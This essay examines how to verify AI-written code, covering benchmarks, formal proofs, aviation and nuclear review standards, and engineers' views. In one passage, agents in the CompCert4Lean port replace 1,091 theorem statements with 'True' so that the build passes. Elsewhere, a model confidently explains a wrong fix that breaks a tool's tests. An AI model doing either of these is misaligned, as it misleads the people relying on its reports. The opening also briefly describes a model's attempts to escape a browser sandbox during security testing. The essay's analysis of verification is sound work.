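A failed attempt to break something is more informative when people know why it failed. In the logs of its bug-hunting system, Mozilla saw the AI model try many times to escape a restricted part of the browser by a route that had worked for human researchers. Those attempts failed because an earlier design change had closed the route. The design change is stronger evidence that the route is closed than the failed attempts, which are consistent with it.

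### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta measured how much an agent gains from a reliable verdict that comes without any explanation. They repeated BOBA-Bench's chains of 20 requests, but when hidden tests failed after any request except the last, they told the agent that external verification had failed. The agent then had one chance to repair the code, in a new conversation, before the next request.

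Across ten models, the average share of chains that ended with all hidden tests passing rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three models the gain could be due to chance. In related runs where one conversation continued through the whole chain, agents failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time if they had repaired a mistake, and 23% to 31% of the time if the mistake remained. Part of that difference may arise because agents are more likely to repair easier mistakes.

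The repairs also broke some passing tests. The share of chains in which an agent did this at least once rose from about 35% to 41% on average, and it rose for every model. An agent that starts a repair in a new conversation has to relearn how the code works and can easily break something else.

Naming the failing tests helped much more than repeating the message. The table shows the share of failures that two models repaired.

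| Model | Message once | Message up to four times | Failing tests named, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

The agents saw only the names of the tests, but a name like "order of exactly 100" can show them what to look at. The better information led to larger edits, which broke other working behaviour more often. This happened in 12% to 13% of repairs with named tests, compared with 5% to 7% of repairs with the bare message.

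To measure the harm from false alarms, Cuadron and Gupta also rejected correct work at random. These runs used 100 chains, each in one continuing conversation.

| Chains completed | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No outside check | 44% | 49% |
| Check with no false alarms | 60% | 64% |
| Check that also rejects 10% of correct work | 58% | 64% |
| Check that also rejects 50% of correct work | 47% | 53% |

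Agents broke correct code after fewer than 2% of these false alarms, but the damage added up over 20 requests. False alarms did more harm when each repair began in a new conversation, with agents breaking a passing test after 4% to 11% of them. When the check rejected half of Claude Opus 5.5's correct work, the model lost its whole gain and spent a third of its calls on problems that didn't exist.

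A team shouldn't expect the same benefit from a model's verdict, because the message in this experiment came from hidden tests and followed every failure. When Opus 5.5 reviewed changes on the same benchmark, it accepted most of the wrong ones, so most failures would have produced no message. GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half of the correct changes, a higher false alarm rate than any in the experiment. A person who tries each new feature and describes what went wrong would probably help more than either model.

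### Comparing independent programs

When nobody has hidden tests or knows the right output, a team can still have a model write several versions of the same program, run them all on many inputs, and compare the outputs. If two versions give different outputs for an input that has only one right output, at least one of them is wrong.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a lower limit on the error rate. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, so the chance of a disagreement is at most the sum of those two chances. When both programs come from the same model and task, the two chances are equal:

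P(two programs disagree) ≤ 2 × P(a program is wrong)

If pairs of programs disagree on 6% of inputs, the programs must be wrong at least 3% of the time on average. Calculating this doesn't require knowing any of the correct outputs.

The researchers tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 inputs. Disagreements between the programs' outputs revealed 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors and 66% of those in HumanEval. With GPT-4o, two programs per task revealed 33% to 40%, and fifty revealed about 82%.

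Agreement was much weaker evidence. On MBPP tasks where the comparison found no disagreement, the programs still gave a wrong output 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. Some of those errors may come from vague descriptions or faulty reference programs, but programs can also share a mistake. In the missile-interceptor experiment, for example, many agents confused the same two circles, and comparing two of their programs would not have exposed the mistake.

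The guarantee also depends on the task having one right answer. If the library's rule on late fines is unclear, one program might charge 4 coins for three days and another 6, and both would be reasonable readings of the rule. The disagreement then reveals a fault in the specification. Comparing the programs can't show which is right, but it gives a person a precise question to answer, such as whether the fine for three days should be 4 coins or 6.

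### Type checkers, static analysers and solvers

A type checker confirms that code uses each kind of value consistently. It would reject code that multiplies a customer's name by 0.9. It can rule out the errors it covers on every input, including those nobody tests. But it would accept both versions of the shop's discount, since `>` and `>=` both compare two numbers.

Static analysers also examine code without running it. They look for risky patterns or trace where data can travel, but they can't check the shop's rule unless somebody writes it into them. They can also miss the kinds of errors they are designed to find. Blain and Noiseux used a solver to prove that certain programs had flaws. In their comparison, static analysers gave few warnings about those programs, and the warnings concerned a risky text-handling function elsewhere in the code rather than the proven flaws.

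A solver searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. For example, a C program might request memory for n four-byte integers. If the computer stores sizes as 32-bit numbers, sizes wrap around to zero at 4,294,967,296. The solver looks for an n where the wrapped size is smaller than n, and it can return n = 1,073,741,825. The program then needs 4,294,967,300 bytes but requests only 4, so it writes far beyond the memory it receives.

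The search produces a specific input that people can try themselves, so they don't have to trust the search. They still have to check that the formula stores numbers the same way the computer does. Most current computers store sizes as 64-bit numbers, and this value of n would not wrap around on them.

A solver can prove that no input makes the code fail, whereas a reviewer's failure to report a bug isn't proof. The shop could ask the solver for an order total at which the code's price differs from the price in the rule. The solver would return 100 for the faulty code, and for the corrected code it could report that no such total exists, which would show that the code follows the rule for every order. However, larger programs often produce formulas that a solver can't solve in a reasonable time.

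### Proofs that a small program can check

When a solver can't settle the matter, a person or model can write a proof and check it with a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean. The author states a theorem, for instance that the code calculates the price set by the discount rule for every order, and supplies the reasoning. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed logical rules. Nobody needs to trust a model that writes the proof, however many failed attempts it made, because the kernel rejects invalid steps. People still have to read the theorem, because the kernel would accept a valid proof that orders of *more than* 100 get a discount even if the rule said 100 or more.

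A large example, which appeared in November 2026, involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. A bug in a compiler can introduce errors into correct programs. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, an older proof assistant. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved its core to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction. The agents completed all 4,908 outstanding proofs. The main theorem states that when compilation succeeds, the resulting instructions behave only in ways the source program allows, provided the source program has no undefined behaviour.

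The project nearly proved much less than it appeared to. An early audit found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become `True`. The software had built without errors because `True` is a valid statement and trivial to prove. Other agents discovered the problem by comparing the translated statements with the originals. Their review was valuable because the kernel can't make that comparison and each finding was easy to confirm. A team writing new software has no original to compare against.

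Even with the finished theorem, users still have to trust Lean's kernel and compiler, the formal definitions of C and of the computer's instructions, and several unverified programs that run before or after the verified part of the compiler, including the parser and the linker. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the new compiler against the old one on more than 18,000 programs and found no differences in the intermediate code they compared.

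One component of the compiler decides where a running program will keep each value. Nobody has verified its method, but a verified checker examines each of its results, just as the kernel examines a model's proof.

The proof also makes later changes safer. After GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours improving the Lean version, a set of 29 programs ran 11.7% faster when compiled with it than with the original CompCert. The main theorem still held, so the team didn't have to rely on a reader's opinion that each improvement was harmless.

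A compiler is easier to specify than most software because it should preserve the meaning of every program it compiles. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on the 500 ordinary bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. In one report, a charting program calculated the limits of a plot from a simplified set of points and cut off part of the picture. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and has a point on each side. Without the second requirement, a box much larger than necessary would also be provably correct.

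Giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification raised the share of reports it resolved from 85% to 95%. It did no better with specifications it wrote itself than with none, and these often covered only part of the required behaviour. The researchers report that 56% of its specifications passed an audit, but that 51% of those from resolved tasks and 92% of those from unresolved tasks failed. These figures conflict if they describe the same set, because fewer than half could then have passed. Still, the work exposed weaknesses in testing, since about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test failed on at least one other input.

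Proving everything in a large project would take too long, so Ma and colleagues describe existing functions with axioms, which are statements the proof takes as given. They call these "the boundary between what we verify and what we assume". In the charting example, one axiom states that an existing function returns every point when simplification is off. The team tests the axioms on many inputs but doesn't prove them. The proof is also about a version of the repair written in a language the verifier can handle, and the evidence that this version matches the Python code comes from tests and audits by models.

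### A parser whose owner rarely reads the code

Few teams write formal proofs, but some have found other ways to depend less on reading code. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a parser that breaks a typed computer command into its parts. Netclaw, an AI assistant that Stannard also develops, uses those parts to determine whether a person has already approved that kind of command. Stannard rarely reads the parser's code and once left Codex to work on it for two and a half days.

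Three properties make this workable. First, the task is narrow, since the parser only describes a command's structure and does not assess its safety. If a command is too complex to analyse, the parser reports that instead of returning a guess. Second, checking is fast. Stannard keeps thousands of commands with their expected results and can run the parser on them in under a minute after every change. Third, Stannard can find mistakes quickly by trying each version in Netclaw, and can add any failure to the collection.

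Stannard has moved human judgement to the specifications, the examples and the expected results, which also contain the remaining assumptions. The original examples came from commands that models had issued in Netclaw, so they should represent ordinary use fairly well. They are weaker evidence about commands designed to confuse the parser, where a mistake could let Netclaw run something nobody approved. Stannard doesn't report an error rate for either kind of command.

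Stannard thinks that most projects lack these properties and that programmers should still read most of the code that models write. An application that handles private data and connects to outside systems has many requirements that are hard to check automatically. But Stannard suspects that teams often overestimate the difficulty, and suggests starting with something small, such as a program that confirms every link on a website works.

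## What safety standards require of a review

Stannard can decide alone how much unread code to accept, but a company that makes software for aircraft or nuclear plants has to convince a regulator. Regulators usually judge the company's checks against published standards. Those standards accept reviews as verification, but only under conditions that a model's approval alone doesn't meet.

### Verification in IEEE 1012 and DO-178C

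NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) reproduces the definition of verification from IEEE 1012, the engineering society's standard for verification and validation. The definition covers both an activity and a result. The activity is evaluating whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions set at the start of that phase. The result is objective evidence that the products conform to their requirements and to applicable standards.

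A reviewing model can do the first, but an approval alone doesn't supply the second. NASA's procedure requires managers to confirm that evidence supports the results of each verification task. Analysts must also consider whether the software will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond under adverse conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013) endorses the 2004 edition of the standard, with some exceptions, for safety systems in nuclear plants.

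The main standard for flight software is DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the agency's rules. A company that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The level depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to D (minor) and E (no effect on safety).

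DO-178C's chapter on verification covers reviews and analyses before testing, as outlined in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). It also covers reviews of the tests and their results. Review is therefore a full part of verification in aviation, but some objectives need more than reading. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) quotes a passage from the standard that states this limit and gives a program's longest running time and memory use as examples.

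Pothon, a consultant on the standard, also summarizes what a company has to establish about source code:

| Objective | What somebody has to establish |
|---|---|
| Compliance with low-level requirements | The code does what the detailed requirements describe, and has no undocumented functions |
| Compliance with the architecture | Data and control pass between the parts as designed |
| Verifiability | The code follows the project's rules for keeping it checkable |
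| Conformance to standards | The code follows the project's coding rules |
| Traceability | The code implements every detailed requirement |
| Accuracy and consistency | For example, numbers don't overflow and the program finishes in time |

A model's verdict of "patch is correct" doesn't show which of these six the review covered. A team could ask for a separate answer and evidence on each, so that it could at least see what the review left out.

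### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012 also defines independent verification and validation. JDN's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, part of a Malaysian government handbook, defines it as work done by an organization that is "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developers. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* requires it for the agency's Category 1 projects and some others.

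Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine and how, and can report problems without the developers' permission. Financial independence means the developers can't end the checking by cutting its budget.

Two models from the same company have little technical independence from each other, even in separate sessions. Models from different companies have only somewhat more. If both models get the requirement in the code author's words, neither has formed its own understanding of the problem.

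Using a different model for the review does not add managerial or financial independence, which concern people and organizations. When one team runs both models, it writes the reviewer's instructions, sets the threshold for reporting a problem, decides how much computation to pay for, and can run the review again if it dislikes the answer. Suppose a reviewer approves a certain piece of wrong code 40% of the time, independently on each run. A team that keeps trying until it gets an approval has a 78% chance of getting one within three runs. A separate department that ran the review once, with its own instructions and budget, would prevent this even if it used the same model that wrote the code. The review would then have managerial and financial independence, but its technical independence would still be weak.

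DO-178C requires independence only for certain objectives, and for more of them at higher software levels. Independence generally means that someone other than the code's author does the check. The standard also lets a tool do this in place of a person, so a reviewing model might fill that role.

### When a tool takes over a check

According to *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a booklet from the programming-tool vendor AdaCore, a tool needs qualification when it automates, eliminates or reduces a process and nobody verifies its output. To qualify a tool, a company gathers evidence that the tool is reliable for a particular use. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence required at each of five levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

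| Use of the tool | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It performs a check, and the result also justifies reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It performs a check and nothing more | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A checking tool needs less evidence than a tool that writes code because it can only miss errors, not introduce them. A coding agent that writes flight software falls in the top row, but it needs no qualification if the company fully verifies the code. If an unqualified model replaces part of that verification, that model lacks the evidence required of a reviewer, and the coding agent loses its exemption because the company has not fully verified its code.

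The exemption for verified output suits a reviewer's findings, which a person can easily confirm. But verifying an approval means doing the review again, so the exemption saves no work on approvals, where a team would most like to use it.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a company to consider first whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If so, the company estimates how likely the rest of its process is to prevent or catch that error. A high likelihood puts the tool at the lowest of three confidence levels, which requires no qualification. A reviewing model could be placed at that level if thorough tests would very probably catch whatever it missed. But the company would have to justify that estimate, and the tests would need to be good at catching the kinds of errors the reviewer misses.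 Tests that another model wrote from the faulty code would be poor support for the estimate.

### A low-fuel warning

Suppose an aircraft's warning light must come on when a tank holds 400 kg of fuel or less. A coding agent writes `fuel_kg < 400`, so the light stays off at exactly 400 kg. The safety assessment has put this software at level B. Under DO-178C, the duties of the company developing it depend on how the company uses a second model's review.

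| | Extra check | Replaces the required review | Also justifies dropping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a person | Still due | Not due for objectives the model is qualified to check | As on the left |
| Tests from the requirements | All due | All due | Some dropped |
| Qualification of the reviewing model | None | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| What an approval counts for | Nothing | The objectives the model is qualified to check | Those objectives and the dropped tests |

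In principle, using the model as an extra check can only help. If it reports that the light stays off at 400 kg, an engineer can confirm this in a minute. If it approves the code, the engineer still has to review the code and the company still has to run its tests. But an engineer who sees the approval may read less carefully. The model would then have reduced a required process, even though the company's plans still describe the model as an extra check.

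Once the model replaces the engineer's review, the company needs evidence for TQL-5. That evidence doesn't include records of how the tool's maker developed it, so a company could in principle qualify a commercial model. But the company has to write down what the tool must detect and then test whether it does. Pothon's example for a conventional tool is a requirement to report an error whenever the code for a design element isn't exactly a certain sequence. The company might require the model to report every comparison that treats a boundary value wrongly.

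A test of such a requirement would be hard for current models to pass. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 5% of these faults, the company could test it on 59 faulty programs, and the model would have to catch all 59. A reviewer that accepted 77% of wrong code, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in BOBA-Bench, would have about a 1% chance of catching all of the first three. A model might do far better on a narrow class of faults, such as boundary errors, but its approval would count only for that class, and a person would still have to review the code for other faults.

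Human reviewers don't have to pass any such test, and in Basili and Selby's experiment professional readers missed nearly half of the faults. Pothon writes that qualification is meant to give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces. By that principle, the model's miss rate should be compared with the engineer's, which few companies know. A company that measured both might find that the model missed fewer faults. The company would still need to show that the model was reliable on this project's code, and to check again whenever the model changed. For tools that a company qualified under the previous edition of the standard, the FAA expects an analysis of the effects of any change to the tool or its operating environment. If a similar rule applied to a model that its provider updates every few months, the company would have to repeat a lot of work.

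If the company also uses the model's approval to justify dropping tests, the tool moves to TQL-4, which does require records from the tool's development. Pothon notes that these can be hard to get for a commercial tool. In this example, dropping tests could also remove the test at exactly 400 kg, which is the best protection against the fault.

### Two unqualified tools

Pothon argued that a company can't avoid qualification by using several unqualified conventional tools. If one earns no credit, several earn none either, or "n x 0 = 0 for any n". The same reasoning would apply to having two different AI models review the code. A second tool may still catch more errors, but the company can't meet an objective by showing that the tool reported none.

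Aviation gives credit for redundancy in the aircraft itself. Where a failure would be catastrophic, a company can sometimes use two independent programs at level B in place of one at level A. Pothon argues that this doesn't carry over to tools. The two programs both run on the aircraft, so one may contain the effects of an error in the other. When two tools review code, only one program runs on the aircraft, so there is no second program to contain the effects of a fault that both tools miss.

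Pothon sees one possible concession at levels A and B, where a company whose checking tool would need TQL-4 might instead use two tools at TQL-5 if it can show that they are dissimilar. The tools must be developed separately or take different technical approaches, and they can't share components such as libraries. Even two tools written in the same programming language might not qualify, because its compiler could introduce the same error into both. It would be hard to show dissimilarity for two language models, since their makers may have trained them on much of the same text. It would be easier for a model paired with a solver. These are one specialist's views, and an industry forum that discussed the subject reached no consensus.

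Models that write proofs have a more promising route. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a 2017 study for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated having a complex verification tool produce a certificate that a separate program can check. A company might then qualify only the checker. The same approach could cover a model whose proofs go through a proof checker such as Lean's kernel.

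### Regulators' positions in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to addressing model reviewers directly. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) applied the principle behind DO-178C to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper sets out an approach and isn't binding. EASA was still working on detailed guidance, and Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list AI-based tools as a work item for 2024 to 2027.

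Engineers who work with these standards doubt that today's qualification process suits AI. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, discussed this at a workshop in June. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) notes that AI results are probabilistic while qualification is designed for predictable tools, and questions whether anyone can estimate a tool's false positives and false negatives. The slides conclude that "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop". Unpredictability seems the weaker objection, since human reviewers are unpredictable too. The question about error rates is harder to answer, because they vary so much with the code under review. EASA, writing about AI in aviation generally, warns that having a human in the loop is not enough and that the person needs a workable role. An engineer who approves hundreds of model reviews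 a day probably doesn't have a workable role.

AIN's *FAA Sets Interim AI Policy* (2025) reports that FAA staff must not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The policy, in the FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services*, covers employees and contractors, so it doesn't prohibit an aircraft maker from using a model. But an FAA engineer who followed it couldn't approve flight software based on a model's statement that the code is correct.

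For medical devices, FDA's 2002 validation guidance is more relevant to an AI reviewer than the agency's most recent step, a discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI. The 2002 guidance calls for independence of review and suggests using staff who had no part in the design. The discussion paper, released for public comment in August 2026, covers devices in which a generative model is integral to the output or function, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026). A model that only reviews an ordinary insulin pump's code during development would fall outside that definition. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

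Standards bodies are preparing more specific rules. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also list ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, and ED-324, an aviation standard planned for publication by the end of 2026.

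## What experienced engineers argue

No regulator checks code reviews at most software companies, so the companies decide for themselves how far to trust a model's approval. In *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, Kerner (2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

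If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 29% gave both answers, so in many organizations both a person and an agent read the code. People differ in how closely they read. In the same survey, 58% said they understand a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, but checking those flags can't reveal the faults the AI missed.

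A larger survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, found lukewarm confidence in AI code review. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 55% had used AI for code review and 47% rated it very or extremely effective, compared with 74% for writing documentation. According to LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), 96% of developers in Sonar's survey don't fully trust AI-generated code.

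### Inference and verification

The argument that a model's approval of code is only an assumption seems to have no single author. In March 2025, Simon Willison, a software engineer with 25 years' experience, said he almost always regretted assuming that code worked when he hadn't run it. That September, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News applied a similar idea to review, writing that when AI reviews AI, "what you're checking is the same as what you're checking it with". Using another company's model as the reviewer would probably help, but the two models might be so alike that nobody could say how much.

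Aviator's *AI Code Review Is Still a Review* argues that a reviewing agent has no authoritative source for what the code should do, so it infers the intent from comments, names and context, and "inference does not equal verification". Aviator sells a competing product. Its argument applies to a reviewer that never receives the original request, like the one in OpenAI's script. But missing intent is only part of the problem, since most of BOBA-Bench's reviewers approved most of the wrong changes even when they had detailed specifications.

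A team can also mistake one assumption for several pieces of evidence, for example when a model writes the code, the tests and the summary from the same misreading. IET's *When the green check proves the wrong thing*, a post on an engineering institution's community site, calls the gap between a team's confidence and its evidence "verification debt". In its example, a payment request times out and the program tries again. A test may show that the retry code runs but not that the customer pays only once.

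Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, is more favorable to model review and thinks that a suitable model's review can increase trust. Böckeler has over 20 years' experience in software and works for Thoughtworks, a consultancy that helps companies adopt these tools. Böckeler separates "computational" checks, such as tests and type checkers, from "inferential" ones, such as AI review, which are slower and less consistent but can judge meaning. Böckeler adds that neither kind reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood instruction, and that relying on AI-generated tests to show that a program behaves correctly is "not good enough yet".

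Böckeler also leaves open whether checks that never flag a problem mean that the code is good or that the checks are poor. A team can find out only by running the checks on code it knows is faulty.

### Seeing the code work

Osmani (2026) argues in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that code doesn't work until the developer has personally seen it do the right thing. Osmani spent years working on Google's Chrome browser and has published a book on AI-assisted engineering. Willison (2025) used nearly the same words three weeks earlier in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*.

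Willison asks developers for two kinds of proof. They should first run the program, put it in a known state, and show that the change has the intended effect. Then they should add an automated test that fails if somebody removes the change. For the shop's discount, the developer would place a qualifying order, check the price, and add an automated test of that order. Willison warns against relying on the automated test alone, because almost every time he has skipped the manual check, he has quickly regretted it.

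Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a case where running the code exposed a wrong diagnosis. The company, which sells security work, makes a tool called Vendetect that looks for copied code. When it crashed for one developer, Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a detailed pull request that rewrote it. The crash was gone, and Claude's confident explanation seemed plausible to the engineer who had written the tool, which made the wrong diagnosis easier to believe. But a few minutes of running the program showed that its output was now empty and its tests failed. The actual cause of the crash was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's computer mishandled.

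That failure was hard to miss, but testing the shop's faulty discount on an order of 150 would not reveal the fault. Willison expects good engineers to test edge cases next, so the value of the demonstration still depends on which cases they think of.

Neither engineer's rule requires anyone to read the code, and Willison has gradually come to read less of it. In October 2025, he suspected that knowing when not to review every line was becoming a key skill, a thought he called "deeply uncomfortable" (Willison, 2025). By May 2026, he no longer reviewed every line of production code either, according to his post *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (Willison, 2026). *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* contrasts that admission with a rule he had stated about a year before, never to commit code he couldn't explain exactly to somebody else. The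 criticism is fair, because it's hard to explain exactly what unread code does.

In August, Willison argued in *64 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”* that "eyeballing" every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. That may be true of a quick look, but it doesn't follow for careful reading, at least of short programs, because Basili and Selby's professional readers found at least as many faults as the testers did.

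Willison's better argument is an analogy with large companies, where engineers use another team's service without reading its code because they trust the team's reputation, and investigate only when something goes wrong. A coding agent has no reputation to lose, but it can have a track record. If an agent has completed 100 routine database queries without a fault, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate on similar tasks below about 3%. The record is little help in predicting failures on unusual tasks, and it is reliable only if somebody would have noticed the faults. Willison acknowledges the danger of "normalization of deviance", in which people grow used to a risky shortcut because it hasn't yet hurt them.

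### How much code a person can review

Depierre (2026) argues in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* that people can't review enough model-written code for human review to work as the usual answer to doubts about it. Depierre, who writes as a software professional skeptical of AI coding tools, relies on research into human review of human code. Reviewers find few further defects after about an hour, and reviews faster than roughly 400 lines an hour are seldom effective. Depierre guesses that most people can manage about two one-hour sessions a day, or 800 lines.

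Willison describes a developer going from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000 with an agent. Reviewing 2,000 lines at Depierre's maximum speed would take five hours of close concentration every day. If the limits are roughly right, the team must give up some of the agent's speed or stop reading carefully. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites evidence that teams stop reading carefully. The analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers and found that as teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31%. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market, but thinks the increase is revealing because nobody decided to stop reviewing.

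Depierre also suspects that people review a model's code worse than a colleague's, and with more confidence. There is less evidence for this, as Depierre partly concedes. *Reviewing AI generated code*, a guide from Augment Code, which sells AI coding tools, cites a Stanford experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those people were writing code, though, not reviewing somebody else's. The guide also cites a study of AI-generated build code, most of which people merged unchanged as soon as the automated checks had passed. They may have only skimmed the code, or they may have read it carefully and found nothing to change.

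Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, gives psychological reasons to expect the effect. Programmers who change unfamiliar code without AI have to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. When they approve an agent's change, nothing tests their understanding, so they can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. People often overestimate how well they understand even everyday devices such as can openers. They also defer to automated systems, accepting wrong suggestions and overlooking problems the system didn't mention. If a model's review reports no problems, the next person to read the code could therefore be less likely to find a fault.

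When a model writes the code, reviewers also lose information about the author. They often know which parts of the code a human colleague understands well and which parts the colleague tends to rush, and they can ask questions. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that a model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so reviewers can't tell where to concentrate. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, worked with researchers at Lund University to design a framework for tools that would mark the riskier parts of a change. They drew on work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 other software professionals. The diagnosis is convincing, but the marks would help only if they were in the right places.

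A model's review should be compared with the review the code would realistically get otherwise, which may be a tired person skimming 2,000 lines. Even so, the model's approval is no better as evidence than its error rates allow.

### Whether review is for catching bugs

In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph Lefkowitz says outright that code review isn't for catching bugs. Lefkowitz, who created the Python networking framework Twisted and would prefer not to use language models at all, argues that people overlook bugs they aren't looking for and get tired of checking for the ones they know to look for. Lefkowitz recommends that teams use tests to catch logical errors and other automatic tools to catch common mistakes. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same kind of bug should take it as a sign that more are getting through, and have the team automate a check for it.

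Lefkowitz considers the social purposes of code review more important. Newcomers learn a team's tools and habits through review, and they can question those habits. A model doesn't join a team this way or learn anything lasting from a colleague's comments. Lefkowitz concludes that teams can't rely on code review to inspect what models write.

The evidence contradicts the strong version of this claim. Coding Horror's *Code Reviews* quotes the software author Steve McConnell, who reports that design and code inspections find an average of 55% to 60% of defects, while various kinds of testing find 25% to 45%. A Mozilla engineer also argued in Oxymoronical's *Tests don't replace Code Review* (2024) that review is important even for a team with excellent tests.

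But McConnell's figures are old, and formal inspection is much more thorough than an ordinary review. Kent Beck, the creator of the development method Extreme Programming, recalls in *Party of One for Code Review!* that IBM's Michael Fagan described such inspections in 1976, with assigned roles, checklists and metrics. Hardly anyone adopted them, Beck says, because they were so tedious. He also admits to having approved changes without enough time to understand them. Lefkowitz is probably right that teams shouldn't count on such hurried reviews to catch bugs, even though careful reading can.

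Osmani points out that a model reviewer doesn't get tired by the thirtieth pull request of the day, so fatigue, one of Lefkowitz's main objections, doesn't apply to it. But people have to deal with the model's findings, and Lefkowitz warns that too many false alarms make them worse at judging the real ones.

A model also can't replace conversation between colleagues. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Willison, observes that having to ask another team about its code was slow but helped both teams discover whether they still agreed about how the system worked. In *Comprehension debt*, Osmani worries that a codebase can look healthy while people's understanding of it fades. They would lose that understanding even if every model approval were correct.

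Beck, who now often works alone with an AI assistant, uses CodeRabbit for two narrower jobs: a sanity check on whether the code does what Beck asked for, and spotting when its structure is becoming too tangled for a person or a model to change safely. Beck is still testing how well it does the second. CodeRabbit sponsors Beck's newsletter, but Beck endorses it only modestly, calling it "a very thorough checklist that can read code" and a poor substitute for programming with another person.

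### What model reviewers find in old code

The best argument for model review is that it finds real bugs people missed. In early 2026 the developers of UDisks and libblockdev, two open-source projects for managing storage on Linux, had Claude Opus 4.6 review about 100,000 lines of existing code, some of it more than a decade old. The model reported 235 issues over repeated runs. The developers checked each problem before changing anything, fixed more than 200, and sent the fixes through ordinary review. The largest group, 41, involved resources such as memory that the program never released. Many were in code that runs only when something else fails, which tests seldom reach.

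The developers also tried Claude on two security flaws they already knew about, both missing permission checks in a program that runs with full control of the computer. Two people had reviewed the faulty change and missed both flaws. Claude also missed them in the first two runs, when the developers asked for a general code review. It found both on the third run, when they told it to concentrate on security.

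The wording of the request affected both the verdict and the findings. When the developers asked for a code review of UDisks, Claude praised the project's security and reported no critical issues. When they asked for a review that reported any bugs, it listed 16, three of them high priority. Claude also ignored the test suites unless the developers mentioned them. The developers were right to treat each run as a search for bugs, not as proof that the code was secure. But people had written this code, so the exercise doesn't show how well a model finds another model's mistakes.

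Willison had a similar experience with Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing data. After outsiders reported security problems, he and Alex Garcia audited the project with three models from two companies. The models found "very subtle bugs". Willison and Garcia then spent almost a week working on and reviewing the fixes. For most of the problems, one person wrote tests that demonstrated the fault and the other fixed it, so both looked at it.

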